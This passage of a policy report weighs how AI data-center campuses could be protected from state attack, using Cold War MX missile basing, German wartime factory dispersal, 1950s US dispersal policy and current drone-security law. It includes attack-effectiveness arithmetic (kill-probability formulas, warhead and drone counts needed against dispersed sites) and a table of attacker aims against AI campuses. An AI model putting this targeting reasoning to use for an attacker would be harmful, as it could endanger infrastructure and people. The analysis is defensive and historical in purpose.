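| Delay a project | Little effect | Best target: fewer chips mean a later model | Slows research on later models and leaves fewer chips to borrow |
| Deny wartime service | Little effect while chips remain | Little effect, since finished models keep running | Best target, especially the chips that do urgent inference |
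| Impose cost | Almost none | Some wasted chip time | Best target, at about $38 billion per gigawatt |
| Coerce | Weak threat | Useful if the victim fears falling behind | Strong threat, because owners and investors have the most to lose |

An attacker can delay a project with little destruction if it knows which campus holds the training run and the developer can't continue the run elsewhere. Denying wartime service depends more on timing than on lasting damage. An attacker that wants to impose financial losses does best to destroy the chips, which account for much of a campus's price, but lost business adds to those losses. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026.

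Coercion works differently because the attacker may not need to destroy anything. Iran's threat against Stargate UAE gave the project's backers a reason to reconsider, even though Iran had not carried it out, as Clancy and Naugle observed in June. Spare copies of the weights do not weaken such a threat, because the people it is meant to frighten are worried about their buildings and their money.

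## How did the United States choose between silos, shelters and mobile launchers for the MX missile?

The United States never found a way to base the MX that would both survive an attack and win enough political support. The MX was a large intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with ten warheads, and in 1979 President Jimmy Carter planned to deploy 200 of them. Over the next few years, officials seriously considered hiding the missiles among thousands of shelters, carrying them on aircraft or small submarines, and crowding them together in extra-hard silos. The plan for 200 missiles in a survivable system eventually shrank to 50 in existing silos, which were still as vulnerable as before (Zwart 2012).

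### Why better accuracy undermined silos

A silo protects its missile only if incoming warheads miss by far enough. The lethal radius is how close an explosion must be to destroy the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy: half of the attacker's warheads land within that distance of the aimpoint. A textbook formula combines the two into the chance that one warhead destroys the silo:

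kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

*Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability* (Medalia, 1981) graphed for Congress the example of a 500-kiloton warhead attacking a silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. The lethal radius is roughly 300 meters. If the CEP is 600 meters, the ratio of lethal radius to CEP is 0.5, its square is 0.25, and the kill probability is 1 − 0.5^0.25, or 16 percent. At a CEP of 300 meters it is 50 percent, and at 150 meters it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 percent.

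Strengthening silos can't easily make up for more accurate missiles. Close to a nuclear explosion, the blast pressure falls roughly with the cube of the distance, so a silo must be eight times as strong to halve the lethal radius. To cancel the improvement in accuracy from 300 to 150 meters, engineers would have had to raise the silo's strength from 2,000 to 16,000 pounds per square inch, and the Soviet Union could then have improved its guidance again.

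Because some missiles fail, an attacker would prefer to target each silo with two warheads from different missiles. If each warhead has an 85 percent chance of destroying the silo, allowing for missile failures, a silo has a 2.25 percent chance of surviving both, and about 22 of 1,000 silos would remain. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to attack on this scale and still have thousands of accurate warheads left.

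The attack would also have destroyed more warheads than it used. The United States had 2,152 warheads on its land-based missiles, in 1,052 silos. By Medalia's count, the Soviet Union could destroy most of these warheads by using one of its own per silo, about a quarter of its suitable warheads. With a ten-warhead MX in each silo, one Soviet warhead could have destroyed ten American ones.

Some critics thought the threat to the silos was only theoretical. Neither side had flown ICBMs over the North Pole, where unknown variations in gravity might throw them off course. The first explosions would also destroy or deflect other warheads arriving nearby in the next few minutes, an effect called fratricide. To avoid it, the Soviet Union would have had to land thousands of warheads on a precise schedule that it could never rehearse in full. American intelligence agencies nonetheless judged that the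 remaining errors were too small to save the silos. Supporters of the MX added that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do. The critics were probably right that a real attack would have been less effective than the formula predicts, but few officials wanted to rely on that to protect the missiles.

### Hiding 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters

In September 1979, President Carter chose to hide the missiles among many shelters. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters, preferably in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, and a crew would occasionally move it from one shelter to another. The other 22 would hold dummies weighing 500,000 pounds each. To hide which shelter held the missile, the transporter would stop at every one, whether or not it had anything to deliver. The design included hatches so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles under arms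 control treaties.

A Soviet planner who didn't know which shelters were full would have to attack them all. If the planner has *W* warheads, sends no more than one to each shelter, and each has a probability *p* of destroying its target, the expected number of surviving missiles is

survivors = 200 × (1 − *p* × *W* / 4,600)

With 2,300 warheads and a kill probability of 0.8, the attacker hits half the shelters and destroys 40 percent of all the shelters. That leaves 120 missiles.

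Air Force planners assumed that the Soviet Union would have about 2,700 accurate warheads available to attack the MX in 1989. At a kill probability of 0.85, the formula gives 100 surviving missiles carrying 1,000 warheads. American planners hoped to keep about that many warheads, so 4,600 shelters would have been just enough.

This calculation holds only if the missiles' locations stay secret. An attacker who knew which 200 shelters were full could send two warheads to each. At a kill probability of 0.8, those 400 warheads would leave eight missiles, whereas 2,300 warheads fired blindly would leave 120. A partial leak would also help the attacker. If spies or sensors ruled out 2,300 of the empty shelters, the attacker could send one warhead to each of the other 2,300, and only 40 missiles would survive.

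Keeping the secret would have been hard because a missile can be detected in many ways, including by its heat, magnetism, chemical traces and ground vibrations. Medalia reports that the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, considered the task "the equivalent of a new technology." Guy Barasch of Los Alamos National Laboratory thought the secret could be kept in the 1980s but worried about whether it still could be 20 or 25 years later. Supporters replied that Soviet leaders could never be sure they had found every missile and were unlikely to risk their country on that assumption, though American leaders had no way to be certain the missiles were still hidden.

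The plan also needed a limit on Soviet warheads. The SALT II treaty would have provided one, but the Senate never ratified it. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that without a limit, the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. If each of 7,000 warheads had an 85 percent chance of destroying its target, the 4,600 shelters would have preserved only about 17 missiles, because the attacker could hit more than half of the shelters twice. To save 100 missiles, the United States would have needed 360 missiles and 8,250 shelters in 1990, and 550 missiles and 12,500 shelters in 1995. It would have had to decide how many to build years ahead, before it knew how many warheads the Soviet Union would build.

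In 1981 the new Reagan administration considered a cheaper version with 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters. Air Force estimates cited by Medalia put its price at $28.7 billion in 1982 dollars, down from $40.7 billion for the larger system. But 2,700 warheads are enough to hit 1,000 shelters twice each, and about two missiles would have survived, 98 percent fewer than in the larger system. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1979 that the shelter program was "indivisible" for this reason.

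### Adding a missile defense

Hiding missiles and defending them can work well together. The Army was developing a short-range interceptor called LoAD, for low-altitude defense, that would sit in a shelter near the MX. If a warhead came down on each of the 23 shelters, LoAD could shoot only at the one headed for the missile. One successful interception would double the number of warheads needed from 23 to 46, because the attacker still wouldn't know which shelter held the missile. *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX* (1980), by Congress's auditors at GAO, found this an economical way to cope with extra Soviet warheads, provided that the Army's cost estimates were credible and the system worked.

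It was very uncertain whether LoAD would work. It would have had less than ten seconds between detecting a warhead and destroying it, with other nuclear weapons exploding perhaps a mile away. Its radar and interceptors would have had to look like an MX to Soviet sensors, and if the Soviets had found the defense, they would have known roughly where the missile was. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also prohibited the system.

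Defending a few known silos is much harder, because the attacker can aim many warheads at each one. In one example from the Office of Technology Assessment, eight warheads attack a single silo. Interceptors in space have an 85 percent chance of stopping each warhead. A second layer near the ground has a 70 percent chance of stopping the first warhead that gets through and a 50 percent chance of stopping the second. The silo then has a 62 percent chance of surviving, which falls to 22 percent if the space layer stops only 65 percent of the warheads.

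### Five workable options, all with serious drawbacks

The Pentagon's 1980 study compared 30 ways to base ICBMs using 11 criteria. The candidates included airships, missiles in orbit, covered trenches and pools of water. It favored Carter's shelters. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) was less convinced. It identified five options that were feasible and had reasonable prospects of survival, which The Christian Science Monitor's *More-secure MX systems studied* (1981) listed when the findings came out in June:

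- Multiple shelters would work if the secret held and the number of shelters kept up with the number of Soviet warheads.
- Antimissile defense of the shelters could reduce the number of shelters the country needed, but it faced the technical and treaty problems above.
- Launch under attack meant firing the missiles before the Soviet warheads landed. It was the cheapest option, at several billion dollars for better sensors and communications, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.
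- Small submarines would carry two or four missiles each outside their hulls. The fleet would need perhaps 51 to 72 boats. The Air Force opposed the idea, and the Navy had little interest in a possible competitor to its new Trident submarines.
- Large aircraft could take off on warning and launch the missiles in midair. Keeping them ready on the ground would cost about as much as the shelters, but keeping them constantly in the air could cost $91 billion over ten years of full operation, in 1980 dollars.

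Estimates of the fleet needed for the aircraft option depended heavily on who made them. One Pentagon office thought it would take 115 C-5 transport planes to keep 100 on alert, and the Air Force thought it would take 291. The planes would have escaped an attack on their bases but then had nowhere to land, because the Soviet Union could destroy the few hundred airfields able to receive them. Building more airfields would not have solved the problem, because 4,600 of them spaced 25 miles apart would fill the continental United States.

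The Office of Technology Assessment did not expect any of the five options to make the MX survivable much before the end of the 1980s, and it did not pick one. The choice depended on which risks the country preferred to accept, which the office called a "judgment which cannot be made on technical grounds alone."

### How the shelters lost, and what replaced them

Ranchers, Native Americans and environmentalists in Nevada and Utah objected to the shelter plan. The Air Force stressed that it would close only 33 square miles to the public, but construction would have brought tens of thousands of temporary workers into dry, thinly populated valleys. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 percent of Utahns belonged, called for an alternative. It worried about water, the fragile desert and the influx of workers, and it said that a nuclear attack on the shelters would mean "near annihilation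 of most of what we have striven to build."

The opposition had influential allies in Washington. Republican Senators Paul Laxalt of Nevada and Jake Garn of Utah had already asked for the 1980 Senate hearings at which both sides argued over the plan. Laxalt was a close friend of Ronald Reagan, who had criticized the shelters during his presidential campaign. There were also doubts about execution. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* credited the Air Force with progress on the missile itself but described directing and coordinating the whole program as a "tremendous management challenge."

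Soon after taking office, the Reagan administration set up a panel under the physicist Charles Townes to review the options. The Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment* described the panel as an ominous sign for the missile's supporters, because it reopened a question they thought was settled. In October 1981 Reagan abandoned the shelters and proposed putting the first missiles in existing silos as an interim measure. The Congressional Research Service compared this plan with the alternatives in a briefing for Congress that November. The plan was awkward because Congress had insisted in 1976 that the MX be survivable.

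Reagan's next plan, in November 1982, was to cluster the missiles instead of dispersing them. Dense Pack would have placed 100 missiles in very hard silos only about 1,800 feet apart, in a narrow strip in Wyoming. The silos would be far enough apart that a single warhead could not destroy two, but close enough that the first explosions would wreck the warheads arriving next. The plan relied on this effect, called fratricide, which critics had earlier cited in defense of ordinary silos.

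The theory behind Dense Pack was better than its reputation suggests, but nobody could test how thousands of tons of dust and debris would affect a stream of incoming warheads. The Soviet Union might have countered it by timing its warheads to explode simultaneously, or by attacking from one end of the strip to the other. Three of the five members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the plan. In December the House of Representatives voted 245 to 176 to remove the money for producing the missile, and Congress demanded another basing proposal.

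Reagan appointed a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, which reported in April 1983. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in Minuteman silos after all, without claiming that this would make them safe. The commission argued that the silos should be judged together with the bombers and submarines. Soviet submarines near the coast could destroy American bombers on the ground within minutes, but Soviet ICBMs needed about half an hour to reach the silos. If the submarines fired first, the United States would have time to launch its missiles after the first explosions. If the submarines waited so that all the warheads landed together, the bombers would have time to take off after the ICBMs were detected.

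For the longer term, the commission recommended a single-warhead missile weighing "about fifteen tons" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*), which could be ready around 1992. The MX weighed nearly a hundred tons. A single-warhead missile is a poor target because an attacker must use two warheads to destroy it, and a light missile is much easier to move.

Reagan accepted the recommendations. His plan of April 19, 1983, put all 100 missiles near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, 50 at a time (Reagan Library, 1983). The White House's *The President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* argued that deployment in silos would make the world more stable, but many members of Congress thought putting ten warheads in a vulnerable silo would invite an attack. In 1985 Congress limited the deployment to 50 missiles.

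### Trucks, trains and submarines

The Air Force kept looking for a better way to base the MX. DSIAC's *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM*, a retrospective from a Pentagon information center, describes more than a decade of work on the problem by the Air Force and the Defense Nuclear Agency. By the late 1980s, one of the two main plans was to put the 50 MX missiles on trains, which would wait at military bases and move onto the national rail network in a crisis. The other was to put the small missile on trucks with hardened bodies. *Comparison of basing modes for land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles* found that the trains were the least expensive mobile system.

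Mobile missiles survive only if they have time to spread out. Suppose a truck leaves its base at 50 kilometers an hour as soon as the enemy fires an ICBM that takes half an hour to arrive. By then the truck could be anywhere within 25 kilometers, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometers. If a warhead wrecks an ordinary truck within 5 kilometers, each warhead covers about 79 square kilometers, and the attacker needs about 25 of them. If the truck is hardened to survive at half that distance, the attacker needs about 100. But if the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes seven minutes, the truck gets less than 6 kilometers away. One or two warheads may then be enough against an ordinary truck, and five or six against a hardened one. If the truck has to stay on roads, the attacker has less ground to cover.

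The physicist Art Hobson similarly concluded, in a detailed comparison, that mobile missiles were stable if spread randomly over large areas but not if bunched at known bases. As few as one to three submarines could destroy 500 warheads at their bases. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that close to half of 500 small missiles on trucks would survive if SALT-type limits held, but that a Soviet buildup could lower that share. A Defense Science Board task force also considered the small missile survivable in at least one form of basing, but costly. After the Cold War ended, President George H. W. Bush canceled the trains and mobile launchers in 1991 and the small missile in 1992.

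The Soviet Union deployed both kinds of mobile missile in the 1980s: the SS-25 Topol on trucks and the ten-warhead SS-24 on trains. Medalia noted in 1981 that it had far more land with few people than the United States, could close off vast areas, and faced no comparable environmental restraints. But the Soviet missiles had the same weakness in a surprise attack, because most of the trucks spent most of their time in garrison.

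The obvious alternative was to put the warheads on submarines. Five Trident submarines, each carrying 24 missiles with eight warheads per missile, would put 960 warheads at sea. Keeping five at sea required a fleet of about eight, since about a third would be in port at any time. The warheads at sea would match the number Carter hoped to save by building 4,600 shelters, and the Soviet Union could not threaten them by adding ICBMs. Supporters of the MX answered that land-based missiles were easier to command and could strike hard targets quickly, and that without them a breakthrough in finding submarines would leave the country badly exposed. That breakthrough has not come, and submarines now carry most of America's deployed strategic warheads.

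### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds and the return of accuracy

Mobile launchers were used in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, with conventional weapons on both sides. Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain from trucks that their crews hid before and after each launch. The US-led coalition controlled the air and flew well over a thousand missions against the missiles and their bases. Its aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, but the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), commissioned by the US Air Force, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most of the reported launchers seem to have been decoys, fuel trucks and other vehicles.

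The hunt still had some effect. By the survey's count, Iraq launched nearly five missiles a day in the first week and about one and a half a day after that, probably because the crews had to spend more time hiding and less time preparing to fire. Mobility saved the launchers, but they fired less often. A similar drop in output would be a serious loss for a system that is valuable mainly because it works all the time.

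The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology has made both hardening and hiding less effective. They calculated that an American ICBM warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying a very hard silo in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. For warheads launched from submarines, the chance rose from 9 to 80 percent. Radar satellites can see trucks at night and through clouds, drones can watch an area for hours, and computers can sort through far more images than analysts could in 1991.

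These figures are stronger evidence about silos than about trucks. A silo stays in place as the attacker's aim improves, but a truck's owner can respond with decoys, tunnels, jamming and less predictable movement. The attacker also has to keep tracking the truck from when it is found until the weapon lands. And a nuclear attacker can't risk missing even a few launchers, whereas one who only wanted to set back a rival's AI program could settle for destroying much less.

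### What carries over to data centers

The formula for silos also applies to conventional weapons. A conventional weapon has a far smaller lethal radius, but modern guidance can bring it within a few meters of its aimpoint. If the lethal radius is 10 meters and the CEP is 5, the kill probability is 94 percent, the same as in the nuclear example. The main difference is that a silo is one small target, while a campus like Fairwater is spread over several buildings, so an attacker may need many hits to destroy all the chips. Strengthening one part of the campus would help only if the attacker couldn't aim at another part instead.

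Spreading out computing capacity also helps with fewer sites than Carter's plan to hide missiles among many shelters. His shelters were almost worthless until they outnumbered the warheads, because nearly all of them were empty. Data centers at ten sites would all be doing useful work. If they were the same size and an attacker fired once at each of two sites, with an 80 percent chance of destroying each, the expected loss would be 16 percent of total capacity. Each additional site would reduce that share a little, so an owner who stopped adding sites early would still benefit. The exception is a large training run, which may need most of the sites to survive.

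Empty decoys look worse for data centers than they did for the MX. Soviet warheads were expensive and a treaty might have limited their number, whereas an attacker can buy drones cheaply and without such a limit. The 1,789 drones the UAE engaged in a little over three weeks of 2026 would have been enough to attack more than a third of Carter's shelters. A decoy campus would also have to imitate the heat and power use of a real one for years, which is harder than matching a missile's weight.

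Another approach, as with the small missile, is to put less value in each place. The AI industry has instead been moving toward ever larger campuses. It has sound technical reasons, but to an attacker a bigger campus is a more valuable target, like a silo whose missile carries more warheads.

A government that dispersed AI compute across forty sites instead of four would also need the consent of more communities. The Air Force could not reassure Nevada and Utah about land and water, even though it planned to fence off only 33 square miles and could cite the Cold War to justify the project. Companies building data centers already face local opposition over power, water and noise.

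## Did spreading out industry protect it from bombing?

Dispersal helped German factories keep producing through heavy bombing in the Second World War, but it greatly reduced their output and failed once the railways stopped running. The United States promoted dispersal in the 1950s, mostly with advice and tax breaks, and had no active program by about 1960. Factories are a closer precedent for data centers than missiles are, partly because private companies usually decide where to build factories and data centers.

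### What bombing did to German factories

American planners took most of their evidence from the Strategic Bombing Survey, which the US government set up in late 1944. Its staff followed the Allied armies into Germany, inspected bombed plants, questioned managers and collected production records.

The best-known case was ball bearings, which most war machinery needed. About half of Germany's came from plants around Schweinfurt. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), a raid in August 1943 cut September production there to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October and did not return for four months. The Germans used the time to spread out the industry, repair machines and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearings, while drawing on large stocks. By the autumn of 1944 production had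 fully recovered, and the Survey found no measurable effect of the raids on essential war production.

The aircraft industry dispersed even more widely. The official in charge planned to split 27 main plants into 729 small ones and had reached about 300 when the war ended, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). Allied bombers hit every known German aircraft plant in early 1944, yet the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942. Dispersal was only partly responsible. Most factories had been running a single shift, so Germany had at least twice the capacity it needed, and an expansion planned in 1943 was just starting to raise output.

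Concealment also helped. Allied intelligence got worse as the factories scattered, and its estimate for 1944 was only 22,440 aircraft. The Allies never found the exact location of any of the small wooden factories that German companies built in forests. One at Gauting took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks. An underground plant at Kematen cost nearly six times as much, provided less than half the working space and was still unfinished after ten months. Building in a forest would not work for a large data center, because trees would not hide its power lines or cooling equipment for long.

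### What dispersal cost

The Survey estimated that bombing and its side effects prevented Germany from building about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when it built 53,000. About half of the loss came from damage to plants. The other half, about 9,000 aircraft, came from moving production and then running it inefficiently at scattered sites. That was about 13 percent of the 71,000 aircraft Germany might otherwise have built.

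This is a rough estimate. The Survey also judged that Germany would probably have lost as many aircraft, or more, without dispersal. Dispersal may therefore have done little more than make up for the losses it caused.

Much of the lost efficiency came from duplicated work. One German official estimated that dispersed production needed 20 percent more workers for jobs such as transport, inspection and keeping track of parts. Experienced managers had to cover many more sites, and toolmakers could not equip all the new workshops on time. The delay in ordering dispersal made matters worse. The Air Ministry finished a plan in 1942, but industrialists objected to the expense, and the general order came only in February 1944, when the factories were already under heavy attack.

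Dispersal also made the industry more dependent on transport, and the Survey concluded that "dispersal defeated itself." Plants making parts for the same aircraft were sometimes several hundred miles apart. When bombing crippled the railways in late 1944, the small factories could still work, but the final assembly plants could not get enough parts.

German planners then tried to concentrate production again, this time underground. A Daimler-Benz engine plant in a gypsum mine still relied on local power and on road and rail links. In March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and also damaged the power cables, the main waterworks and the access road. The mine suffered no serious damage, but its managers concluded that an underground factory needed its own power and water to keep working.

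### The plants that were hardest to disperse

Synthetic oil plants, which made fuel from coal, were too large and complex to break up easily. The largest, Leuna, had heavy antiaircraft defenses and several thousand repair workers, who had it partly running again about ten days after the first attack in May 1944. But bombers attacked it 22 times in all, and the Survey found that it averaged only 9 percent of its capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Germany's largest synthetic rubber plant also stopped, because it used hydrogen from Leuna.

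Electricity might have been an even better target. Peter Galison's *War against the Center* (2001) recounts that German officials feared a campaign against their power stations, which were few, hard to repair and unable to store electricity. The Allies dropped only 0.5 percent of their bombs on the electrical industry.

A frontier campus has more in common with Leuna or a power station than with an aircraft factory. Nobody can stockpile computing, and chips that already run day and night have no spare hours to make up for losses. The damage may also be harder to repair. The Survey often found heavy machine tools still usable under the rubble, but fire ruined their motors and electrical controls, and AI chips are much more like the controls.

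Inference fits the aircraft precedent better than training does, and it avoids some of the transport problem because no site has to wait for another. A training run split among several sites would depend on the links between them, much as German assembly plants depended on the railways.

Bombing has also become more accurate. In World War II, only about 20 percent of the bombs that American crews aimed at precision targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and the Allies needed 6,552 bomber flights to keep Leuna mostly shut. A modern attacker with guided weapons would need far fewer, so the defender would gain less repair time for each weapon the attacker used.

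### The American dispersal program

After studying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Survey recommended in 1946 that the United States partly disperse its industrial and population centers. The National Security Resources Board, which advised the president on preparing the economy for war, took up the idea in a pamphlet, *National security factors in industrial location* (1948), which warned that dense groups of factories were inviting targets. Few companies acted on the advice, and most of the roughly $18 billion that American businesses were spending each year on new plants and equipment went to areas that were already industrial.

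The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began the next year. In August 1951 President Harry Truman (1951), in *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, told federal agencies to favor dispersed sites when they awarded defense contracts, emergency loans, scarce building materials and certificates of necessity, which let companies write off the cost of new plants faster. The policy covered mainly new and expanding plants, because Truman worried that breaking up existing industrial centers would be a remedy "worse than the ill."

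The board explained the rules to companies in a booklet, *Is your plant a target?* (1951). New industrial areas were to be 10 to 20 miles from dense cities, factory districts and major military bases. They also had to be small enough, and far enough apart, not to become targets themselves. The booklet recommended more than one transport link and alternative sources of power, which would have helped the dispersed German factories. The distance rule was based at least partly on informal advice. Charles Wilson, the head of defense mobilization, told industrialists that a veteran of the bombing of Germany had convinced him that 10 or 20 miles was reasonably safe.

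According to Galison, the Commerce Department showed communities in 1952 how to map their danger zones. Planners moved a transparent four-mile circle over a map to find places where it enclosed either 16,000 workers in defense-related industries or 200,000 residents. They joined these places into a "target zone" and drew a line ten miles outside it. New defense plants were supposed to be built beyond that line. A company seeking a certificate of necessity had to attach such a map to its application.

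In 1952, Project East River, a study by a group of universities for the government, proposed going much further. It recommended federal money for roads, schools and sewers in satellite towns, and federal war-damage insurance only for businesses that dispersed. A third of the 1,000-page report became public in January 1953, according to Physics Today's *Project East River* (1953). By 1955 the project's participants were disappointed with the results and admitted that they had underestimated the political and economic obstacles.

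### What companies, cities and Congress did

By June 1955, projects worth $30 billion had qualified for the tax break, and soon afterward officials had approved 58 of the local surveys. The $30 billion is weak evidence that the policy moved factories. The government also used certificates of necessity to speed up defense production, and many companies already wanted cheap land outside cities, so some would have built in the same places anyway.

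Dispersing an existing industry was extremely expensive. In 1954 Ben Moreell, chairman of the steelmaker Jones & Laughlin, warned that ten hydrogen bombs could destroy three-quarters of American steelmaking. He supported dispersing a quarter of the industry's capacity, at a cost of about $10 billion. A company that paid its share would have had higher costs than a competitor that did not move, and would have benefited only in a war.

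Congress resisted because dispersal could move jobs from one district to another. In July 1951, members from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes defeated a proposal by Albert Rains of Alabama to force new defense plants into less populated inland areas. Time's *National Affairs Spread Out* reported that Truman's order a month later caused an uproar in Congress. Truman had tried to limit opposition by keeping dispersal within each local market area, so that a factory might leave Detroit but not Michigan. At a conference that September, representatives from Alabama and Louisiana still asked how the policy would bring industry south. A few years later, Representative John Fogarty of Rhode Island refused to vote for the Defense Production Act while it contained a clause on "geographical dispersal," because he feared that federal agencies would interpret it too broadly.

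Dispersal threatened cities' tax base as well as jobs. Milwaukee was unusually willing to consider it. Its 1954 report proposed banning new buildings in the city center unless they replaced old ones, but the author expected some of the plan's measures to reach the Supreme Court. Dispersal was still national policy under a federal order at the end of the 1950s, but there was "no active program of dispersion," according to a congressional hearing on civil defense for 1960 quoted by Ptak (2015).

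### Hydrogen bombs and missiles

Hydrogen bombs also made the spacing rules out of date almost as soon as they appeared. RAND (1952), a research organization that worked for the Air Force, concluded that these bombs would make it far more certain that the United States could cripple Soviet industry. American factories would be vulnerable in the same way once the Soviet Union had them.

The distance at which a bomb causes a given level of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive power. A 10-megaton hydrogen bomb is about 500 times as powerful as the 20-kiloton bomb dropped on Nagasaki, so

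500^(1/3) ≈ 8

and damage that once reached one mile would reach about eight. A factory ten miles from the edge of a target zone would have had little margin left. Radioactive fallout could also force workers out of factories that the blast had spared. An American test in March 1954 spread fallout over more than 7,000 square miles of the Pacific.

Planners could have required a distance of 50 miles instead of 10, but that would have moved factories away from their workers and suppliers, which Truman had promised not to do. Missiles then cut the warning time to half an hour or less, and growing arsenals made it possible to aim a separate warhead at each important plant, a problem the MX shelters later faced too.

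The Soviet Union does not seem to have done much better. *The Effects of Nuclear War* found little evidence that the Soviets had made dispersal a national policy, although a Soviet civil defense text recommended it. China went much further in the 1960s, when its Third Front campaign built factories deep in the interior.

### Did the bomb build the suburbs?

Galison argues that the fear of atomic attack helped drive American industry and housing out of city centers. Dispersal became a patriotic duty, and the government supported it with tax breaks and highways. President Dwight Eisenhower promoted the interstate highway system partly to meet the needs of atomic war, and Congress approved about $25 billion for it in 1956. Galison acknowledges that housing shortages, land prices, racial tension and better transport were already encouraging this move.

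Others think the bomb had much less effect on suburban growth. Market Urbanism's *Terrorism and cities, then and now* (2011) calls the bomb a "minor footnote" and attributes the same view to Robert Fogelson, who wrote a history of American downtowns. *Disaster and decentralization*, a study of American cities in the Cold War, takes a position in between. It argues that plans for surviving an attack contributed to suburban growth in subtle but widespread ways.

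The skeptics have the better case on where people and factories went. The federal policy applied mainly to new defense plants, while much of suburban growth was housing, and plans for a national highway network dated from the 1930s. Galison's evidence is stronger on how officials and executives thought. Thousands of them learned to look at their own cities as a bombing planner would, even if most chose sites for ordinary business reasons.

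### AI campuses in the countryside

AI companies are now building many of their largest campuses outside big cities without any dispersal program. They want cheap land and sites that can supply hundreds of megawatts quickly, which is why they have built in places like New Carlisle, Indiana, and Abilene, Texas. Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, is one exception.

A rural location provides less protection than it would have in 1951. The old distance rule was meant to protect a factory from a bomb aimed at a nearby city. An attacker with accurate conventional weapons can aim at the campus itself, so the distance to the nearest city hardly matters. The number of campuses, how much compute each one holds, and whether they share a power supply matter more. By the 1951 booklet's standard, a gigawatt campus is too large wherever it is.

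A government that wanted AI companies to build more, smaller campuses could attach conditions to things they need, such as permits, power connections or defense contracts. The American experience suggests that companies would accept conditions that cost them little and lobby against the rest. In the 1950s, members of Congress fought to keep factories that employed thousands of their voters. But a data center has few permanent workers, so the strongest opposition is likely to come from the places that would receive the new sites, as it did with the MX shelters.

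## Can a few large AI campuses be fortified?

Guards, fences and counter-drone equipment can protect a large campus from intruders and small attacks at modest cost. Air defense could greatly reduce the damage from a state's drones and missiles but might not keep the campus running, and nothing practical would save it from a nuclear weapon. Burying a campus would protect it better, but the delay in construction could cost its owner more than the digging itself would.

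### The case for one strong campus

One big site is easier to guard than many small ones. Fairwater Wisconsin covers 315 acres, so if it were square it would need about 2.8 miles of fence. Ten sites with a tenth of the area each would need almost nine miles, plus ten gates and ten teams of guards. Fewer employees would need access to a single site, so the owner could vet each one more thoroughly. Model weights would travel over fewer outside links where spies might intercept them. Training would not slow down, because the chips would stay close together.

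Owners could spend much more on security without adding much to the total price of a campus. Dunton (2025), writing for a trade association of security companies, says many data centers spend 5 percent or less of their construction budget on physical protection, and major companies building at scale sometimes spend less than 1 percent. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) puts the 2025 cost of construction, excluding chips, at about $10.7 million per megawatt. At that price, raising the security share from 1 to 5 percent would add about $430 million to a one-gigawatt campus, or roughly 1 percent of its price with chips.

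### Intruders and small drones

This extra money would help most against saboteurs. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes attacks with homemade explosives on generators and other outdoor equipment at American data centers, and says such attackers are more likely to be Americans than foreign agents. Companies have responded with more guards, biometric checkpoints and robot dogs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

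A fence does not protect a campus from its own employees. The American Security Project points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. It also cites industry surveys in which insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders, but its source is a study of data breaches, which is weak evidence about physical sabotage.

Owners can do much less about drones, partly for legal reasons. A private company that interferes with a drone in flight commits a federal crime, according to Guidepost Solutions' *Navigating the SAFER SKIES Act*. The SAFER SKIES Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, extended counter-drone powers to state and local police, according to the FCC. Under the rule that implements the act, officers with basic certification may only detect drones, track them and warn their operators. Officers must train in person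 at an FBI center before they may disable a drone, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule*.

Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* that by July 2026 the center had given this training to people from only 46 agencies. The country has roughly 18,000 police agencies, so most rural campuses probably have nobody nearby who can legally bring down a drone.

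Several proposals would change this:

- A Senate bill from April 2026 would let trained staff at critical sites stop drones themselves and would provide up to $250 million in grants, according to McNabb (2026), in *New Senate Bill Targets Drone Threats to Critical Infrastructure*.
- In May the Federal Aviation Administration proposed letting critical sites apply for limits on drone flights overhead, as FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* (2026) announced. Autonomy Global's *BREAKING Rulemaking Watch* lists big data centers among the eligible sites. Private owners currently need a government sponsor to get such a restriction, according to the law firm Venable (2026).
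- European governments are considering similar powers for infrastructure companies, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026).

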